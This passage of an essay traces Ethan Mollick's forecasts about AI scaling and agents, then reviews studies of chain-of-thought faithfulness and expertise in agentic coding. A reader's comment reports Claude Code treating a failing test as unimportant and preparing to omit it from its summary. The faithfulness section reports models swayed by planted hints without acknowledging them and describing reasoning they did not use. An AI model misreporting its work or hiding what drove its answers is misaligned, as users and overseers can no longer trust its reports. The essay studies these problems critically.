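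The cost figures have the same gap. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article argued that open-ended work also involves retries, checks and a person who signs off on the result, and expected the cost of these to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year.

### Mollick's forecasts

*What just happened*, published on 19 December 2024, covers o1 and o1-pro but not o3. Mollick calls using more computing power when a model answers "a key to making models better at problem solving" and sees no sign of a major slowdown ahead.

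Two months later, Mollick saw his first clear Gen3 model, xAI's Grok 3. xAI had trained it with more than ten times the computing power of GPT-4, and it had the highest benchmark scores he had seen from any base model, meaning one without added reasoning. He concluded that the first law still held. Grok 3 arrived near the start of the period he had forecast for Gen3 models, 2025 or 2026.

Mollick had originally put Claude 3.7 in Gen3 as well. Anthropic then told him that the model had used less than 10²⁶ operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He corrected the post and treated the change as small, but it undermines his scheme. By his own account, Claude 3.7 was similar to Grok 3 on benchmarks and cleverer for his purposes. If a model that cheap could match a Gen3 model, a model's generation was no longer a good guide to its ability. He had already used the label loosely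 in December, when he called Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash a "small Gen3 model".

The February post also highlights falling prices, from about $50 per million tokens for the original GPT-4 to 12 cents for the more capable Gemini 1.5 Flash. But a reasoning model may write dozens of times as many tokens per answer as other models, so a lower price per token doesn't necessarily make each answer cheaper.

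His Gen4 forecast is difficult to check because companies say so little about their training runs. Mollick had also hedged in September 2024, writing that even if companies hit a ceiling on training larger models, AI could keep improving by using more computing power for thinking. Ord believes something like this happened. He thinks pre-training stalled, while reinforcement learning and longer thinking kept progress going. If Ord is right, Mollick was wrong to think a ceiling unlikely for the next couple of generations, but right that AI could keep improving despite one.

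Mollick also wrote in September 2024 that independent agents were "likely just around the corner". By December he was trying out early ones for comparison shopping and for monitoring a construction site. But on the last day of the year, Willison (2024) wrote in *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024* that agents still hadn't really happened. In November 2025, more than a year after his prediction, Mollick wrote in a passage Willison quoted that the era of the chatbot was "turning into the era of the digital coworker". In February 2026 he published a guide to choosing an AI in "the Agentic Era".

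By then companies could also use inference compute to run many agents at once. *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026) reports that Ord calls such swarms a new form of inference scaling. In Ord's analysis, a swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to do equally well. Each of the four used only half as many tokens as the single agent, so in theory the swarm could finish in half the time. Using ten times as many agents achieved only as much as giving one agent three to five times the tokens. A swarm therefore needs more tokens than a single agent to improve an answer, but it can do so faster.

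Longer thinking has also made some of Mollick's older advice less useful. In September 2024 he still recommended prompts that took a model through a task one step at a time. Mollick (2026) reports in *The Dot and the Swarm* that newer models plan the steps better themselves, and that spelling them out now helps much less.

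## How the human role changed after o1

The last section of Mollick's One Useful Thing essay is headed "From Co-Intelligence to…". o1-preview left little room for the back-and-forth of co-intelligence. It worked out how to approach a problem without his help, which is why he calls planning a form of agency, and then returned a complete result. Mollick writes that he could still check its reasoning for mistakes, but felt less connected to the output and less able to influence its direction. He described this as different but not necessarily bad.

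This was one user's experience, mostly with one task, the teaching simulator that o1-preview built from two prompts. Mollick still played an important part in the crossword, because the model solved all the clues only after he told it that 1 down was APPS. He goes much further in his prediction that people will have to work out how to "stay in the loop" as AI systems approach real autonomy. He expects them to need this to catch errors and, even if the AI made none, to keep in touch with the problems they are trying to solve.

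Some readers recognized the feeling. One commenter on One Useful Thing had enjoyed playing Sherlock Holmes to GPT-4's Watson and sensed that this was ending. Another, who supports university faculty, wanted to work in smaller chunks, with people deciding the roles and personalities in a teaching simulator and o1-preview moving ahead quickly with the technical parts.

### From partner to audience

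A year later, Mollick called AIs that work this way "wizards". His September 2025 One Useful Thing post, *On Working with Wizards*, describes a user who makes a vague request, waits, and receives something impressive without having helped make it.

His main example was his own first major academic paper, which had taken him more than a year to write and had passed peer review at a major journal. He told GPT-5 Pro, then OpenAI's most powerful model for paying users, to critique the paper's methods, find better ones and apply them. After nine minutes and 40 seconds, it returned a detailed critique, for which it had apparently run its own statistical simulations. It also found a small, previously unnoticed error involving numbers in two tables that the paper did not explicitly connect.

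Mollick confirmed that the error was real. Such a mistake is hard to find but fairly simple to check once someone points to the two tables. But he could not tell how GPT-5 Pro had found it, or whether the model had done everything else it reported.

He also had Google's NotebookLM make a video about recent AI progress from his book and roughly 140 of his posts, and had Claude turn a teaching spreadsheet about a desk manufacturer into one about a cheese shop. He found no factual errors in any of the three outputs. But he had chosen tasks in his areas of expertise, and someone working outside their field would have been much less likely to notice a mistake.

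Mollick concludes that AI becomes more opaque as it becomes more competent, so people need it most for the tasks they are least able to check. He recommends "provisional trust", which means asking whether a result is useful enough for its purpose instead of whether it is completely correct. This is reasonable for a first draft or a list of ideas. It is less helpful when a hidden error could do serious harm, because the user then needs to know how likely such an error is. Mollick acknowledges this difficulty, writing that a driver whose GPS is wrong soon reaches a dead end, but that errors in AI analysis become harder to detect as the analysis improves.

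### Tools that let the user watch

One reader replied that opacity is a design choice. An agent works through tool calls, such as opening a file or running a test, and the company that builds it can decide whether to show them. The reader often interrupted Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, usually because it was treating a failing test as unimportant and was about to leave it out of its summary.

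On 18 November 2025 Google released Gemini 3 together with Antigravity, a program in which AI agents work with the files on a user's computer. In *Three Years from GPT-3 to Gemini 3* (One Useful Thing, 2025), Mollick describes asking an agent to collect his past predictions about AI and search the web to see which had come true. The agent read all his posts and gave him a plan to edit or approve. He made small changes, let it build a website, and suggested improvements afterward. He writes that he felt in control because the agent had checked in with him and he could see its work. Gemini 3 led most benchmarks at the time, so in this case a more capable model was not more opaque.

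But Mollick still needed to know the subject. He also gave Gemini 3 a directory of decade-old research files on crowdfunding and asked for an original academic paper, without suggesting a topic. After a couple of vague requests for improvements, it produced 14 pages. He thought the idea was good, but some of the statistical methods needed work and some of the theorizing went beyond the evidence. A reader without research training could easily have missed both problems.

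Mollick concluded that the "human in the loop" was changing from someone who fixes the AI's mistakes into someone who directs its work. In these two tests he did some fixing and some directing.

### Handing over whole projects

By June 2026, Mollick was writing about co-intelligence largely in the past tense. *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence*, published on One Useful Thing, announced his new book and placed his earlier one in "a world of chatbots". He added that AI companies had never meant the partnership to last, since OpenAI's charter aims for highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Such systems had felt distant to him until the first real coding agents arrived in late 2025.

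In the post, Mollick describes giving AI different roles in producing his book. He wrote every chapter draft himself, partly because readers expect an author's own views and partly because he finds long AI writing dull. AI models commented on the chapters and checked facts, though he also read every source he cited. Claude Code built the website in minutes, with some corrections from him. For a page addressed to AI agents that might recommend the book, he had OpenAI's agent, Codex, test versions on dozens of models and give him a final draft. He thinks AI's help made the book better, but suspects that it may have resolved some of his intellectual struggles too quickly or subtly redirected his thinking.

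On 30 June, Mollick published "The twilight of the chatbots" on One Useful Thing. He reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable worked on its own for nine hours on complex software projects, which he thinks would have taken a team well over a week. He does not describe the projects or how he checked them. He advises people who use agents to think of themselves as managers, and offers a possible preview of other workplaces in OpenAI, where, he writes, a quarter of workers run at least four agents at once every week.

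The underlying study, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), analyzed how people used Codex and gives a slightly different figure. In the week before 11 June 2026, 28.6% of OpenAI's workers had five or more agents running at once at some point. Customers used Codex very differently.

| | Individual customers | Business customers | OpenAI workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users of ChatGPT or Codex who had used Codex in the past 28 days | under 1% | 17.3% | almost all |
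| Codex's share of all output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Users who never ran two agents at once during the week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |

The study warns that OpenAI is not representative, because its workers know the models well, face no usage limits, and had training sessions on Codex. Mollick describes the research as a joint project with academic economists, but two of the academics worked on it as paid OpenAI contractors. The token figures measure the amount of text the AI produced rather than the useful work that came out of it.

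Mollick is right that the change inside OpenAI went well beyond programmers. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), its legal, finance and recruiting departments switched to using mostly Codex around April 2026, and the average lawyer or recruiter there now produces more than 85% of their output tokens with it. Outside OpenAI, the average user in a legal job produced only 1.9% that way. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* gives a later figure for business customers, a 108-fold rise in weekly legal users since February, but a multiple that large usually means very few people used it at the start.

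People were also delegating larger tasks. Johnston and colleagues used an AI model to estimate how long requests from a small sample of individual Codex users would take an experienced person. The share of users who made at least one request estimated to take more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. OpenAI calls these estimates directional rather than exact.

In *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, published on 20 October, the day *Co-Existence* came out, Mollick (2026) described delegating the post's own charts. He gave a couple of sentences of suggestions to an "orchestrator", a Claude agent that starts other agents and passes on instructions. In minutes, the agents did research, graphing, layout and citations that would have taken him hours. He chose among the versions and repeatedly told the agents to "make it better". Claude also noticed that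 he had miscounted the months between his two books, which is why the title has 30 instead of 28.

*Co-Intelligence* described "centaurs", who divide work between themselves and AI, and "cyborgs", who blend the two. The new book adds the "conjurer", who summons agents, assigns them work, and judges the results. Mollick considers this the most powerful way to use AI, but warns that the user loses control over how the agents do the work. Although the agents caught an arithmetic error he had made, he still needed a way to check their work for mistakes.

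### Checking the work by reading the reasoning

The 2024 essay suggested one way, which was to check the model's reasoning for mistakes. This works well only if the user can see the reasoning and it shows what actually led to the answer.

Many users see only a summary of a model's reasoning, as Mollick did with o1-preview. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) compared the main providers in March 2026 and found that Anthropic showed app users summaries and developers raw reasoning, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed raw reasoning to both. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and judged only the final assessments, because the reasoning summaries were often empty and left nothing reliable to score.

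Even the full chain of thought may leave out something important. Researchers call it "faithful" if it correctly describes the factors that determined the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Other researchers had examined the model's internal workings as it added 36 and 59. It combined a calculation with something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and 60. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it instead described carrying digits from one column to the next.

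A common test is to add a hint to the question. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with six kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor favored that answer, and another was that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. If the model switched to the suggested answer, Young counted it as influenced and had another AI model judge whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

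The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in their chains of thought in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. It was 79.4% when the hint was presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but 35.5% when it referred to the model's own earlier answer. A rougher keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who reads only the answer would miss most of these mentions.

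The percentages depend heavily on the method. Scoring the same responses a second way raised Young's overall figure to 82.6%. For DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, Young's main method gave 74.8%. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) had reported 59% for the same model in a similar test, and only 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Training models to reason therefore seems to have made their explanations more faithful, though still far from complete.

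Planted hints are also artificial, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge that such tests can overstate the problem. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) instead asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of ordinary questions, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X, where one answer must be yes and the other no. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered that a river in India is not south of a salt flat in Argentina, on the grounds that the two are in different hemispheres. When the researchers reversed the question, it usually answered no again, this time on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Either explanation would look plausible to a reader who saw only that one.

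GPT-4o-mini, the worst model, systematically contradicted itself in this way in 13% of the pairs, compared with 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget. These rates are much more reassuring than Young's, although the test detects only one kind of unfaithfulness.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used experiments to look for the causes of odd behavior in models' responses. An AI agent found the behavior, edited the prompt, and measured whether the behavior changed. One model misread what a piece of code did in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30. That model was not writing out its reasoning, but in reasoning models the method also found many behaviors whose causes were hard to predict from the visible chain of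 thought.

People also have trouble evaluating these reasoning chains. In the user study *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants' trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when the reasoning was flawed, and missing steps were the hardest errors for them to detect. Earlier research cited in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) found that people check an answer only when doing so takes little effort.

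Reading the reasoning can still expose a wrong assumption, as it did when o1-preview searched for real galaxy clusters. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that chains of thought tend to be faithful when the model needs them to reach the answer, which is more likely on hard problems like that crossword. But a chain that looks sound is weak evidence that the answer is right. A record of the agent's actions is more useful, because it shows whether a test failed however the agent describes it.

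Going through the work itself is often the most dependable check. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that Andrew Hall, a professor at Stanford's business school, asked Claude Code to update a five-year-old paper on voting by mail. It gathered new data, ran the analyses and drafted a new paper with little prompting. Hall then hired a graduate student to audit the result by hand. The student found that much of it was right, but also found a number of errors and data the agent had not collected.

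### Expertise, jobs and lost practice

Expertise should still matter if somebody has to judge the work. Mollick's June post cites Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) for this, a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read the transcripts and rated each person's expertise in the task, so an accountant who knew exactly what a program had to do could count as an expert without knowing how to code.

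Novices' sessions ended in success verified by hard evidence, such as a passed test, 15% of the time. For users at the intermediate level and above, the rate was 28% to 33%. Occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice.

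The study also complicates Mollick's point about planning. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. But Anthropic left out sessions that ran without a person interacting, which make up a substantial share of use, and people probably make a smaller share of the decisions in those.

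The link between expertise and success is plausible but not proven. Anthropic strengthened the evidence by comparing sessions of similar type, value and subject. But Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and a user may look more expert in a session that happens to go well. Anthropic also could not see whether anyone later used the code.

A reader of One Useful Thing took a harsher view in the comments on Mollick's original essay, calling these tools "fundamentally labor displacing and not labor augmenting" and doubting that his closing question had a comforting answer. Penguin, which publishes Mollick's *Co-Existence*, describes the book as arguing the opposite, that interaction and not replacement will define AI's future. The studies of Codex and Claude Code can't settle this disagreement, because they measure how people with access to the tools use them, not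 how many people employers need. Johnston and colleagues cite research on job postings that found demand fell in occupations open to automation and rose in those where people work with AI.

In the wizard post, Mollick worries that each task a person hands over is a lost chance to build the judgment needed to evaluate the result, and he asks how anyone can learn to verify work in a field they have not mastered. Anthropic's figures suggest this would harm beginners most. Most of the gain in success came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of a field may be enough to direct an agent well, but beginners who delegate everything may never acquire it. The study did not test this, since it rated people's existing expertise and did not track whether using the agent changed it.
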